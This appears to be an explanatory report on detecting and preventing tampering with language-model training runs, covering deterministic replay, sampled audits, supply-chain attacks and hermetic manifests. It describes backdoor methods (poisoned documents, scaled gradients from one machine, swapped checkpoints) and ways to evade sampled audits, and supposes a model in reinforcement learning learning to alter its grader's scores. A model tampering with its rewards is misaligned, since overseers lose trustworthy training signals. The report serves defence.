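Computers do most of the arithmetic of training in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds off the rest. Because of this rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different answer. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and the first 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and the second 4 is lost in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

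Real formats keep more digits, but the same thing happens. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 32-bit arithmetic. Adding 10⁻⁶ to 10⁸ and then subtracting 10⁸ gives zero, while doing the subtraction first gives 10⁻⁶.

A GPU splits a long sum into thousands of parts and computes them at the same time. The fastest code for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others, adds each partial result to a shared total as soon as it is ready. The order of these additions varies, so the rounding does too. Qiang and colleagues repeated the same gradient calculation ten times on the same kind of GPU. The largest deviation in any one value averaged 0.00024 for one type of attention and 0.00049 for another, and fell to exactly zero when they fixed the order. Differences of this size hardly matter in a single step, but they compound over a long run.

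Running on different hardware adds more differences. Some chips calculate a × b + c in one instruction and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. A CPU, an Nvidia GPU and an Apple GPU will each generate a different sequence of random numbers from the same seed. Many data loaders also divide examples according to the number of GPUs, so a run on 24 GPUs may put different examples into each batch than a run on 48.

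Software updates can have the same effect. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new GPU driver can change the exact bits of a result even if the program is unchanged. PyTorch's deterministic mode guarantees identical results only for one release on one platform.

### The claim that a mismatch proves nothing

Cesarano and Monperrus conclude from this that comparing outputs cannot verify training. They consider an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a backdoored checkpoint with valid signed records. In that case "a hash mismatch proves nothing," because an auditor who repeated the run on clean machines would get a different file even if the original run had not been compromised.

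Some stages around training, such as preparing the data and quantizing the finished model, can be made to give identical output, which an auditor can check by comparing hashes. For training itself, one proposal is to measure how much clean runs normally differ and test whether a repeated run falls within that range.

Google engineers repeated most of the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on Google's own chips instead of GPUs. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run covered about 5.93 trillion tokens in its first stage and closely matched the original's loss and its results on text held back from training. The engineers were not trying to match the original bit for bit, and a comparison this loose would probably not catch a backdoor.

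The comparison exposed a fault in the data loader that had caused Google's model to memorize text and so look better than the original. A backdoor would be much harder to spot through such a comparison. Many of the backdoors that researchers have planted barely changed ordinary performance, and 250 poisoned documents would have almost no effect on an average over trillions of tokens.

Cesarano and Monperrus are right about most training runs today, but not about training in general. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, calls full reproducibility "difficult but not impossible" and cites earlier work in which Chen and colleagues exactly reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model. They recorded the random choices in each run, replayed them, and patched the operations whose results varied.

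### Open-1B, a run that others can replay

In September 2026 Gensyn, a company building a network for training models on other people's computers, released a language model whose training was designed to be replayed. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.61 billion weights, trained on 400 billion tokens. The run took 80,957 steps over 29.5 days on 48 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Anyone should be able to repeat any step and get the same bits, even on an ordinary processor or an Apple computer.

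To make arithmetic repeatable across chips, Gensyn's library RepOps adds the terms of each sum in a fixed order and, when it multiplies and adds, rounds after each step. It also treats subnormals, the tiny values that CertiK's hardware backdoor relied on, as zero on every chip because Apple's GPUs already do. Instead of using each chip's random-number generator, RepOps computes the number at position i directly from the seed and i, so the result doesn't depend on which GPU needs it or how many GPUs there are.

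An auditor can also regenerate the starting weights from the seed, which was 42. Programmers often use 42 as a default, so there is little reason to suspect that it was chosen for a hidden purpose.

The data has a fixed order too. The seed determines which source supplies the next document and how the documents within each source are shuffled. The program joins the documents into one long stream and cuts it into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. In the main part of the run, each step used the next 1,152 windows. Window 130 went to GPU 34 of 48. On a cluster of 24 GPUs, it would have gone to GPU 10, but the step would have contained the same windows.

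At every step the cluster also hashed its batches, weights, optimizer state and gradients. To check a step from the main part of the run, an auditor's computer does the work of all 48 GPUs in turn:

1. It loads the weights and optimizer state from just before the step and rebuilds the step's windows from the seed.
2. It computes the gradients for the first GPU's six small batches and adds them in order.
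3. It does the same for the other GPUs, adding up the eight GPUs of each machine in a fixed order.
4. It combines the totals from the six machines in the same pairs as the cluster did: ((g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄)) + (g₅ + g₆).
5. It updates the weights, hashes the result and compares the hash with the published one.

Even averages can differ in the last digit, because a CPU divides by six directly, whereas a GPU may multiply by a rounded value of one sixth. Both the cluster and the replay therefore multiply by the rounded value.

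With these rules in place, a mismatch proves that either a fault occurred or the cluster did something other than the declared step. Altered loss code, examples added in the data loader and a swapped checkpoint would all produce weights that differ from the replay's. An intruder could try to publish the hashes of a clean run instead, but would have to carry out that run to learn them, and the released checkpoints still wouldn't match them.

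The team tested this on a small scale during training. Technical problems split the run into seven segments, and after each restart the cluster repeated some steps. The hashes of the repeated steps let the team confirm that the run had resumed correctly. Donaghy and colleagues report no results from outside auditors.

A successful replay shows that Gensyn followed its declared recipe, but not that the model is safe. The training data contains about 332 million documents, most of them web pages. If some were poisoned, every auditor would reproduce the backdoor and every hash would match. Donaghy and colleagues say an audit doesn't remove bias either, but lets people see exactly which data the bias could have come from.

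Auditors also have to rely on RepOps, which Gensyn describes as proprietary. The training run and the replay both use it, so a backdoor in the library could affect both in the same way, much as a compromised compiler would affect two parallel software builds. Gensyn also has a commercial interest in the method. It launched a sale of a digital token for its network and, in the announcement, promoted deterministic verification as a feature of the network.

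### What the replayable run cost

RepOps made training much slower. The table compares its training speed with that of an ordinary PyTorch version of the same model, in thousands of tokens per second, on machines with eight GPUs each.

| Machines | Ordinary PyTorch | RepOps | PyTorch's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 42.1 | 6.8 times |
| 2 | 534 | 82.7 | 6.5 times |
| 4 | 923 | 159.7 | 5.8 times |
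| 6 | 1,136 | 217.5 | 5.2 times |

The gap narrows on more machines mainly because PyTorch loses more of its speed to the slow network between them. These figures leave out hashing, which took about 6 seconds of a typical 28-second step. With hashing included, RepOps processed 169,400 tokens per second on six machines, so PyTorch was about 6.7 times as fast. Gensyn expects to eliminate most of the hashing time by hashing on the GPUs.

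The comparison also somewhat understates how slow RepOps is, because Gensyn saved time by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit integers, while the PyTorch version used 16-bit numbers. When RepOps used 16-bit numbers too, it was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on one machine. The lower precision also made the model's final loss about 0.2 higher than that of the PyTorch version. Because training was slow and resources were limited, Gensyn trained Open-1B on only a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and Open-1B scores lower on most benchmarks.

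### Determinism on one kind of hardware

A company that wants to check its own training run can accept a weaker guarantee, which costs much less. It could repeat the run on a second cluster with the same GPUs and software, so it only needs results that are deterministic on that hardware.

The largest example is DeepSeek-V4, a family of language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Yang and colleagues describe its training system as deterministic from end to end. DeepSeek used its own matrix multiplication library in place of Nvidia's, which can add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. In the gradient calculation, it gave each group of GPU workers a separate place to store partial sums and added those sums in a fixed order. It also set its compiler to avoid shortcuts that change the bits of the results. In most major cases, the new matrix multiplication is reportedly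 at least as fast as the standard method it replaced.

DeepSeek's system is good evidence that a leading developer can train deterministically at scale. Unlike with Open-1B, outsiders using different hardware can't expect to get the same bits. A second cluster of the same kind would be enough for an internal check, although the two clusters, like SolarWinds' pipelines, could share software flaws.

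*DASH* explains why determinism can be slow and how to recover some of the speed. FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for computing attention, has a deterministic mode that forces the GPU's workers to add their results in a set order, so a worker that finishes early has to wait. Qiang and colleagues found that this reduced throughput by up to 37.9 percent in the gradient calculation for attention.

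Giving the workers different starting points reduced the waiting. With four workers and four shared totals, the workers begin on totals 1, 2, 3 and 4, then move to 2, 3, 4 and 1, and so on. No two workers need the same total at once, and each total still receives its parts in a fixed order. This and a related schedule made the deterministic calculation up to 1.28 times faster. The ideal schedule was not always the fastest in practice, because it sometimes needed more fast memory than the GPU had or spent too long passing signals between workers.

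Attention is only part of the work in a training step, so the new schedules saved less across entire blocks of the model, about 5 percent on average compared with the older deterministic mode. Qiang and colleagues, two of whom work at ByteDance, say this matches internal experience on thousands of GPUs. They also say deterministic training is increasingly standard in industry.

| Method | Where the bits agree | Reported effect on speed |
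|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode | The same kind of GPU | Up to 37.9 percent slower in one part of the step |
| Qiang and colleagues' schedules | The same kind of GPU | Up to 1.28 times faster than that mode |
| DeepSeek-V4's matrix multiplication | DeepSeek's own training setup | Equal or better in most major cases |
| Open-1B | Processors, Nvidia GPUs and Apple GPUs | 5.2 to 6.8 times slower for training, without hashing |

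In future, getting identical results on different hardware may slow programs down less. Yang and colleagues changed the compiler for Triton, a language for writing GPU programs, so that it adds numbers in a fixed, balanced pattern. They tested 27 programs on two generations of Nvidia GPU, and 19 ran within 10 percent of their usual speed. They also built a tool that can establish that two compiled GPU programs will give identical bits, without running either one. These results concern individual operations, so a whole training run might not keep the same speed.

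Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat than pretraining. The model trains on its own answers, so a tiny rounding difference can change one token and, with it, the rest of the answer. The text may also depend on which other requests the GPU is handling, since a larger batch can change the order in which numbers are added, and so how they are rounded. Yang and colleagues report that an earlier fix for this reduced matrix multiplication speed by about 20 percent. A company would also have to record every response the model received from outside programs, because a replay cannot recompute them.

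### Checking some of the steps

Replaying everything may be too expensive, so an auditor might check a random sample. Suppose an intruder altered m of a run's N steps and the auditor replays k of them. Writing C(N, k) for the number of ways to choose k steps from N, the chance of finding at least one altered step is:

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

The fraction is the chance that the intruder altered none of the chosen steps. For Open-1B, N is 80,957, and checking 1 percent of the steps means k = 810. The chance of detection is then about 1 percent if the intruder altered one step, 10 percent for 10 steps and 92 percent for 250.

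The last figure is encouraging if an intruder spreads 250 poisoned documents across the run, because nearly all of them would land in different steps. But an intruder who edits the weights directly needs only one step, and a sample of this size would miss it 99 times out of 100. The auditor also has to choose the sample after the hashes are fixed, or the intruder could avoid the chosen steps.

The formula assumes that the auditor can start at any step, but Gensyn released checkpoints only every 100 steps. Donaghy and colleagues do not explain how to get the state at the steps in between. The obvious way is to load the nearest earlier checkpoint and replay forward, so checking step 12,380 would mean replaying 80 steps from step 12,300.

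This greatly increases the computation needed. At the speed Gensyn measured, one H100 would take about 15 minutes per step in the main part of the run. If every state were available, replaying 810 steps would take roughly 200 GPU-hours. But 810 random steps would fall into about 510 different 100-step stretches, and reaching them all would require replaying about 30,000 steps, or 37 percent of the run. That would take about 7,500 GPU-hours. The auditor could also compare the hash of every step replayed along the way, which would raise the chance of catching a single altered step from 1 percent to 37 percent.

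Gensyn could have saved the state after every step instead. Each state takes about 16 gigabytes, so saving them all would have taken 1.3 petabytes, compared with 13 terabytes for the checkpoints it kept. A single state of a model with a trillion weights, stored the same way, would take about 10 terabytes.

Another option is to choose whole stretches at random. Eight stretches contain 800 steps, so the work is about the same as for the original sample of 810. How well this works depends on where the intruder made the changes:

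| Altered steps | 810 separate steps | 8 stretches, changes scattered | 8 stretches, changes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 250 | 92% | 92% | 3 to 4% |

An intruder who knew about the method would make all the changes close together. This might weaken a backdoor made from poisoned documents, since Souly and colleagues found that the documents were less effective when packed into fewer batches. It would not affect an edit of the weights.

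An auditor has to replay every training step to be sure of catching one that was altered. This can be faster than the original training, because auditors can replay the stretches between saved checkpoints in parallel. With one H100 for each of the 810 stretches, a full check of Open-1B would take about two days but would still use around 21,000 GPU-hours in total. Gensyn hopes that many volunteers will share the work, each certifying a few steps. That could succeed for a small open model, though someone would need to guard against false certificates. A company that keeps its data secret could not use volunteers.

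### Checks that need less than a full replay

Before Open-1B, researchers had proposed checks that take less computation. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, the trainer saves checkpoints along with a record of the batches used between them. A verifier repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and accepts the result if the new weights are close enough to the saved ones. This works on ordinary hardware because it allows for rounding differences.

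An attacker can exploit this allowance by aiming for weights that differ from the honest ones by less than the permitted amount, or by forging a record whose steps all pass the test. In an Open-1B step, one poisoned window would be only one of 1,152 contributing to the gradient, so the verifier would need a very tight limit to notice it, but clean runs will fail if the limit is too tight.

Proof-of-training-data, a later method by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, tests whether the checkpoints fit the data the trainer declared. For example, a model tends to do slightly better on text it has just trained on, and a verifier can look for this effect. The method is a reasonable way to detect whether a trainer left out or replaced a large part of the data. Donaghy and colleagues object that both methods give only probabilistic evidence and could miss a backdoor, which may need only a few examples.

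Verde, which Gensyn describes as a verification protocol for machine learning on untrusted computers, settles disputes between parties who ran the same job and got different answers. It is built on RepOps. The parties first look for the step where their results diverged, comparing hashes from the middle of the run and then from the middle of whichever half contains the divergence, and so on. For a run as long as Open-1B's, this takes at most 17 comparisons. A second search finds the first operation within that step that differs, and a referee repeats only that operation to see who was right.

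*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) applies a similar search to cases where a client has paid someone else to train a model. If an auditor's run differs from the trainer's, the client learns exactly where, and can refuse the model, take legal action or question the auditor.

The search can settle a dispute with little computation, but the dispute arises only after two parties have each run the whole job. The search also relies on at least one of them being honest and uncompromised. For a company worried about intruders, Verde would therefore be most useful after a parallel run, to find where the tampering began.

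### The price of a second run

Compiling most software a second time costs little, but the cost of repeating a training run varies widely. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes pretraining a model with 3.8 billion weights in 43 hours on eight rented GPUs. OpenRSI, a research group that builds tests for AI research agents, lists 20,864 H100-hours for one round of reinforcement learning on a model with 122 billion weights.

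Vergnes also mentions a project that used eight H100s for about 33 hours and cost roughly $1,000, or $3.80 per GPU-hour. The table applies that price to the other runs. The first and last rows are illustrations. A company with its own GPUs would pay a different rate.

| Run | GPU-hours | Cost of repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on one GPU for a day | 24 | $90 |
| Vergnes's pretraining run | 344 | $1,000 |
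| OpenRSI's reinforcement learning run | 20,864 | $79,000 |
| Open-1B | 32,000 | $122,000 |
| Pretraining on 100,000 GPUs for 90 days | 216 million | $820 million |

Almost anyone can afford to repeat a small fine-tuning job. Repeating a run on 100,000 GPUs would double a very large bill and occupy machines that the company wanted for its next model. Even a 5 percent loss of speed from determinism would cost about $41 million in that example. RepOps's slowdown of more than five times would rule it out at that scale.

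The method that works on all hardware is hard to justify, even for a small model, if the only aim is to catch an intruder. At the speeds Gensyn measured, ordinary PyTorch could have trained a model like Open-1B in about 4,700 GPU-hours, compared with the 32,000 that Gensyn used. Two deterministic runs on identical GPUs would therefore take much less GPU time than one run that can be replayed on any hardware, unless determinism more than tripled the time each run took. Replay on any hardware is worthwhile mainly when outsiders need to check the result.

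A company could repeat all of the fine-tuning but only a sample of the pretraining, replayed from saved checkpoints. Repeating the fine-tuning would cost relatively little, and a backdoor planted at that stage has the least further training to survive. In the $820 million example, replaying 1 percent of the run would cost about $8 million, plus the cost of making the run deterministic. That would probably catch poison scattered over hundreds of steps, but it would probably miss a single altered step.

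### Recovering from an altered run

SolarWinds still had clean source code after the attack, so it could compile a clean version of Orion once it had a trustworthy build server. Most of the cost of recovery came from removing the intruders, replacing the signing certificate and rebuilding the build system.

A company with a backdoored model would face those costs and also have to retrain. It could restart from the last clean checkpoint if it had kept one. If an intruder had altered Open-1B at step 20,001, Gensyn could keep the first 20,000 steps, but repeating the other 60,957 would take about three weeks on the same 48 GPUs. The company would then have to repeat every later stage, such as fine-tuning and quantization. Tampering in the last stage of training would be much cheaper to undo, provided the company could show that the earlier checkpoints were clean.

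Finding the last clean checkpoint is difficult without deterministic training. Testing the saved checkpoints with a known trigger may not identify it, because a model may pick up a backdoor gradually, and an early checkpoint might contain traces that don't yet affect its behavior. Replaying the training between checkpoints would locate the first altered step. If the company could neither test the checkpoints nor replay the training, it might have to start again from random weights.

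A developer can't delete a backdoor from a model the way one could delete SUNBURST's class from the source file. The developer could try to remove it with more training on clean data, which costs less than repeating the run, but experiments by Zhan and colleagues suggest that this often weakens a backdoor without reliably removing it.

A deterministic rerun would also give the company the exact model it would have had without the attack. An ordinary retrained model can give different answers from the old one on individual questions, even when their average scores are close, so customers may notice changes unrelated to the backdoor. Even after a deterministic rerun, the company would have to repeat its safety tests, because it ran the earlier ones on the altered model.

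## Isolated and hermetic training runs

Replaying a run can expose tampering after it has happened, but replaying the largest runs in full would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Preventing tampering would be cheaper, and SolarWinds and SLSA use three controls to do it: isolation, ephemeral environments and hermetic inputs (inputs that developers fix in advance). Since 2023, attackers and security researchers have found each of these controls missing in projects that AI developers rely on.

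### Isolation and shared caches

Ultralytics publishes a widely used Python library for image-recognition models. In December 2024 an attacker got malicious code into four of its releases on PyPI, the public index from which most people install Python packages. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the project's own release workflow published the first of them, and the attacker had targeted that workflow's cache of files from earlier jobs. As at SolarWinds, the attacker could change the published package without changing the source code.

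*Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that malicious code in the Ultralytics packages mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers, and that the packages were available for more than 12 hours. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) reports that users noticed the published code differed from the code on GitHub and the new version kept the processor fully busy. A backdoored checkpoint would give neither sign, because it has no source text to compare line by line and altered weights take no more computing power to run than clean ones.

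Isolation would have stopped the first malicious releases, because SLSA requires that an isolated platform prevent builds from adding false entries to a cache that other builds use. It would not have stopped the later ones, which the attacker uploaded directly with an old PyPI access token that the project had never revoked.

PyPI advises projects not to use shared caches for releases, but the weakness persists. In May 2026, attackers combined a poisoned cache with two other weaknesses to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of tools for web developers. Publishing them took six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

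Sharing caches across a training cluster saves thousands of machines from repeating the same work. One kind of cache holds compiled GPU programs. The first job to need a calculation compiles it and stores the result under a hash of the source code, and later jobs with the same source load the stored program. An intruder who could write to this cache could put an altered program under the right hash. Every later job with that source would then run it, even if the training code was clean, because the hash identifies the source and doesn't verify the compiled file. Giving each run its own cache would prevent this. The run would have to compile everything again at the start, but that adds little time to a job that lasts weeks.

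It is harder to isolate the machines within a run from each other. They work on one calculation together and combine their gradients at every step. With n machines, the run uses the average:

G = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

An intruder who controls only the first of n machines can push the weights in some direction d by sending g₁ + n·d instead of the machine's true gradient g₁, which changes the average from G to G + d. Adding honest machines does not dilute the attack, because the intruder multiplies d by n. Many runs cap the length of the averaged gradient, which limits the push in one step but not the total over many steps. The other machines could reject unusually large contributions, but the intruder could then use a smaller d and take longer.

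Isolation has to cover every machine in the cluster, because one compromised machine defeats it. As with ordinary builds, administrators who can override the controls remain a risk.

### Short-lived machines and saved state

PyTorch, a framework that many developers use to train models, once built and tested its code on machines that were reused from one job to the next. In January 2024 the security researchers Adnan Khan and John Stawinski described how they had exploited this the previous summer. GitHub required a maintainer to approve jobs from first-time contributors, so the researchers first got a typo fix accepted. Their next submission ran on PyTorch's machines without approval. They left a program running and used it to collect credentials from later jobs. They could have used those credentials to tamper with PyTorch's releases, but they reported the problem to Meta instead.

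Using a new machine for every build job would have removed the SolarWinds attackers' program when the first job ended. A training job can last for weeks, so the same practice gives an intruder much more time. Gensyn's Open-1B run took 29.5 days in seven segments, so even if Gensyn had replaced every machine at each restart, an intruder could have stayed on one for about four days on average. At the run's typical speed of 28 seconds per step, adding one poisoned document to each of 250 steps would take less than two hours.

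A company could replace machines more often, say every night, by saving a checkpoint and resuming on clean machines. The intruder would then have to break in again each time. This would not undo any damage to the weights, because the new machines would load them from the checkpoint. Unlike an ordinary build, which can start from source code each time, a training run has to carry its state forward.

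An attacker can also target the saved state itself. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), recommends signing every checkpoint of a long job on a shared cluster, so that an attacker cannot make the job load a corrupted one after an interruption. Google's signing library leaves checkpoint signing off by default because signing very large files can delay the run.

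The delay should be manageable if the machines share the work. Meiklejohn and colleagues signed Llama at about 1.2 gigabytes per second. At that speed, one machine would take about 2.3 hours to process the 10-terabyte state of a model with a trillion weights, but 100 machines could do it in under 90 seconds. The check would catch a checkpoint that someone swapped in storage, but not weights that an intruder had altered in memory before the run saved them.

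### Fixed inputs and the two LiteLLM attacks

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets programs send requests to many companies' language models. In early 2026, its release pipeline always installed and ran the newest version of a security scanner called Trivy, without checking a version number or hash, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. When attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, the pipeline downloaded it automatically.

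Two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI on March 24 and stayed up for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy but says early evidence suggested that the attackers had bypassed the pipeline and uploaded the packages directly. The attackers probably used the pipeline to steal credentials, not to alter a build. This account does not fit Cesarano and Monperrus's description of LiteLLM as a case in which a compromised pipeline injected code into its own output and signed it.

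After their paper appeared, a second attack came closer to that description. LiteLLM had by then moved to a new pipeline with isolated environments and stricter controls. On October 21, 2026, the company's own pipeline built, signed and published another malicious version, as LiteLLM later acknowledged. That version was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, according to a post on the PyTorch Korea forum, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026).

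The attack began with a master key that someone had committed to a public repository in May. The key led to the theft of three GitHub tokens, according to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026). The attackers used stolen tokens to submit and approve the malicious release, according to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026), which appeared before LiteLLM had published its final account.

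Fixed inputs would have kept the malicious Trivy out of the pipeline in March. They also protected people who ran LiteLLM's official container image, which specified the exact versions of its dependencies. In October, fixed inputs would probably have made little difference, because attackers who can approve a release can also approve a new list of inputs.

Training environments need the same protection. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that many jobs build on shared container images, so an update to one of Nvidia's images changes the environment of every job that inherits from it. A company that rebuilds its training image from the newest packages could also pick up malware, such as the malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package that attackers published in May 2026. Pinning every version by hash prevents unexpected changes but delays security updates. That delay is reasonable for a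 run with no internet access, where an outsider would find it harder to reach an unpatched flaw.

An attacker can also hide malicious code in a file that the developers have declared. In the XZ Utils attack of 2024, the attackers disguised a backdoor as test files for a compression tool, then changed the build scripts to unpack it into the finished program. A hermetic build would have fixed those files by hash and still produced the backdoor. Gazzillo's *Defining Software Development Pipeline Code Attacks* cites work showing that limits on what the build step may access would have prevented the attack, because compiling a program does not normally require its test files. A training cluster could apply similar limits. The program that tests a checkpoint needs to read the weights but not change them, and the data loader does not need to read the key that signs checkpoints.

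### What IBM's testers did to training platforms

Companies hire IBM's X-Force Red team to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes seven attack scenarios the team has carried out against clients' training platforms. All seven rely on valid credentials, which an attacker might find on a shared drive or in public code, or obtain by phishing.

In one scenario, the testers found a token for the client's code repository and added a malicious command to a training project. When the platform fetched the latest code and ran it, the testers gained control of a machine on Amazon SageMaker, a cloud service for training models. A run with fixed inputs would have rejected the changed file because its hash would not have matched the recorded one.

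In another, the testers used stolen administrator credentials to attach a startup script to a notebook, an interactive workspace in which researchers write and run code. When they restarted the notebook, the script gave them full control of its machine. SUNSPOT's scheduled task served a similar purpose on the Orion server. That task was stored on the server's disk, but the notebook's script was part of the platform's settings, so replacing the machine would probably not have removed the script. A short-lived environment therefore needs trustworthy settings as well as a clean machine image.

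The testers also replaced stored models. On SageMaker, they needed write access to the storage that held the model files, but only read access to the training platform. A company that reviewed only who could change models through the platform would have overlooked the testers. Checking the file's hash against a protected record before loading it would have exposed the swap.

These replacement models used Pickle, a file format that can include program code, and ran the testers' commands when someone loaded them. They did not contain a learned backdoor. The tests show that an intruder with ordinary stolen credentials can swap a model file, but not that the intruder could usefully change the model's behavior.

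There seems to be no public case of an attacker planting a backdoor in a production checkpoint by tampering with its training run. The closest case is from 2024, when a ByteDance intern interfered with training, but nobody has reported a backdoor there. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that such attacks have not happened, because a successful one would be hard to notice and a company that found one might not announce it.

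### A manifest for one run

Chaudhuri and colleagues describe an ideal arrangement in which each job comes with a manifest, a list of its inputs and outputs, and a sandbox blocks access to everything else. Suppose a company wants to fine-tune its own model on 100,000 examples of coding work, using 64 GPUs for two days. A manifest for that run would have to cover at least these inputs:

| Input | What the manifest fixes | What could change otherwise |
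|---|---|---|
| Training code | The approved version and a hash of the copy that the machines load | The loss calculation |
| Settings | A hash of the file with the learning rate, batch size and number of steps | How strongly each example affects the weights |
| Environment variables | Every name and value | Which method a library uses for a calculation |
| Container image | Its hash, not a label such as "latest" | Any library inside it |
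| Software outside the container | The versions and hashes of the operating system, GPU driver and firmware | The arithmetic, or who can read the GPU's memory |
| Compiled GPU programs | An empty cache or a hash of each program | The operations that the GPUs carry out |
| Hardware | The type, number and arrangement of GPUs | The order of additions |
| Starting checkpoint | A hash of every file | Whether the model already has a backdoor |
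| Tokenizer | A hash of its vocabulary and code | How text becomes tokens |
| Training examples | One hash for the whole set and one for the code that prepared it | What the model learns |
| Random numbers | The seed, who chose it and the shuffling rule | The order of the examples |
| Test data | Its hash and the rule for choosing the final checkpoint | Which checkpoint the company releases |
| Saved states | A rule that the run may load only states it has recorded | The weights after a restart |
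| Network | The addresses that the job may contact | Anything that the job downloads |

The company can use one hash for all 100,000 examples and still check them individually. It hashes each example, then hashes the results in pairs, level by level, until one hash remains. To check an example, the loader needs only one neighboring hash from each level of the resulting tree. That is 17 hashes for 100,000 examples, or 544 bytes with SHA-256, and would be 29 hashes for Open-1B's 332 million documents.

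Checking each example as the loader reads it narrows the gap between approval and use that SUNSPOT exploited, but does not close it. An intruder who controls the machine can still add an example to the batch after the check, and the sandbox cannot block this because the batch is in memory rather than in a file.

Some data is also hard to freeze. Chaudhuri and colleagues mention data that a company generates continuously, such as anonymized search logs. To use it in a hermetic run, the company would have to train on a snapshot. When the white paper appeared in 2024, Google had not yet decided how detailed its own records of a dataset should be. The options it was considering ranged from the dataset's address alone to a structure covering every record in it.

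Staff often change a long run after it starts. They may lower the learning rate when the loss jumps or drop a dataset that turns out to be faulty. According to the white paper, training often consists of improvised steps that no central configuration records. Because restarts are expensive, many training libraries also let staff "sideload" new data or code into a job while it runs. An intruder could use the same feature to add data or code that a manifest written before the run would not list.

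One solution is to treat every change as the start of a new build. The company would save a checkpoint, write a new manifest with that checkpoint's hash as the starting point, and have someone approve the manifest. Open-1B would have had seven manifests, one for each segment. But at $3.80 per GPU-hour, pausing 100,000 GPUs for an hour to wait for approval would cost $380,000, so staff would be tempted to bypass the process. The manifest could instead allow some changes in advance, such as any learning rate within a stated range, and require the run to log them. New code would still need a new manifest.

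### Inputs that respond during the run

A company can freeze pretraining data before training starts, but much of the data for reinforcement learning is produced during training. The model may use a search engine or run code during a task, and a grader, which may be another language model, scores the result. The search results, code output and scores all affect the weights, so a hermetic run would have to control the programs that produce them.

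Fixing the grader's version is fairly easy when the company runs the grader itself, because the manifest can include the hash of its checkpoint. It is much harder when the company rents the grader from an outside provider. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent in three months, with no earlier version for customers to return to. If a grader changed like that during a run, it would start to reward different answers even though every file in the manifest stayed the same. An intruder who controlled the grader could use rewards to teach the model a behavior without directly modifying the training code or the weights.

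The company can replace most outside tools with fixed copies inside the cluster. For example, a model could search a stored collection of web pages and install packages from an internal library, but it would get no practice with pages that change, disappear or return errors. If the task requires a live service, the company would need to record the service's responses to replay the run. That record could also help investigators, but it would not stop a malicious response from affecting the weights.

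Isolation also has to contain the model being trained. A compiler does not normally run the program it is compiling, but in reinforcement learning the unfinished model may run commands on the company's machines. If those commands could reach the grader, the model might learn to change its scores instead of doing the task. The model's tools therefore need to run in a separate environment from the grader, the data loader and the weights, even if no outsider is involved.

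### What laboratories say they do

OpenAI stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training runs have no live internet access. OpenAI did this to contain its models, but the restriction should also make attacks harder. An intruder would lose one way to control a program on the cluster, and a job could not download a malicious package mid-run. Cutting off the internet does not by itself make a run hermetic, because the job could still load an altered checkpoint or dataset from internal storage unless the file was checked first.

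Google's Binary Authorization for Borg system controls which programs can run on the company's production cluster. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, it requires several people to approve code changes and an approved, hardened build system to compile them. It also protects job configurations. A program altered during its build, as SUNSPOT altered Orion, could run only if that build system had produced it.

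These rules cover the software that trains a model better than they cover the training itself. The white paper says higher SLSA levels are particularly hard to reach for models because training is long, resource-intensive and difficult to sandbox. It describes the manifest and sandbox as an ideal that would need a company-wide mandate, and does not say Google had implemented them. Google may have made progress since 2024.

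Anthropic's best-known security commitments concern theft. The company said the ASL-3 safeguards it activated in May 2025 were meant to make its model weights harder to steal. The measures it listed included requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave its systems. The five security levels that the research organization RAND published in 2024 also grade protection against weight theft.

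Some of these measures would also hinder tampering, especially the requirement for two people. Limits on outgoing data would do very little to stop it. A thief has to copy out a file that may be several terabytes, but the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used on their largest model came to less than two megabytes of text. An intruder can send that much into a cluster without causing unusual traffic. A security standard that covers tampering would need limits on what enters a run and checks on what changes during it.

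### Who can change the checks

Under SolarWinds' rule, developers control what they build but not how the company validates it. Under the same rule in AI training, researchers would still choose the data, the network and the loss. A separate group would control the sandbox, the checkpoint hashes, any replay of the run, and the step that blocks a release when something does not match.

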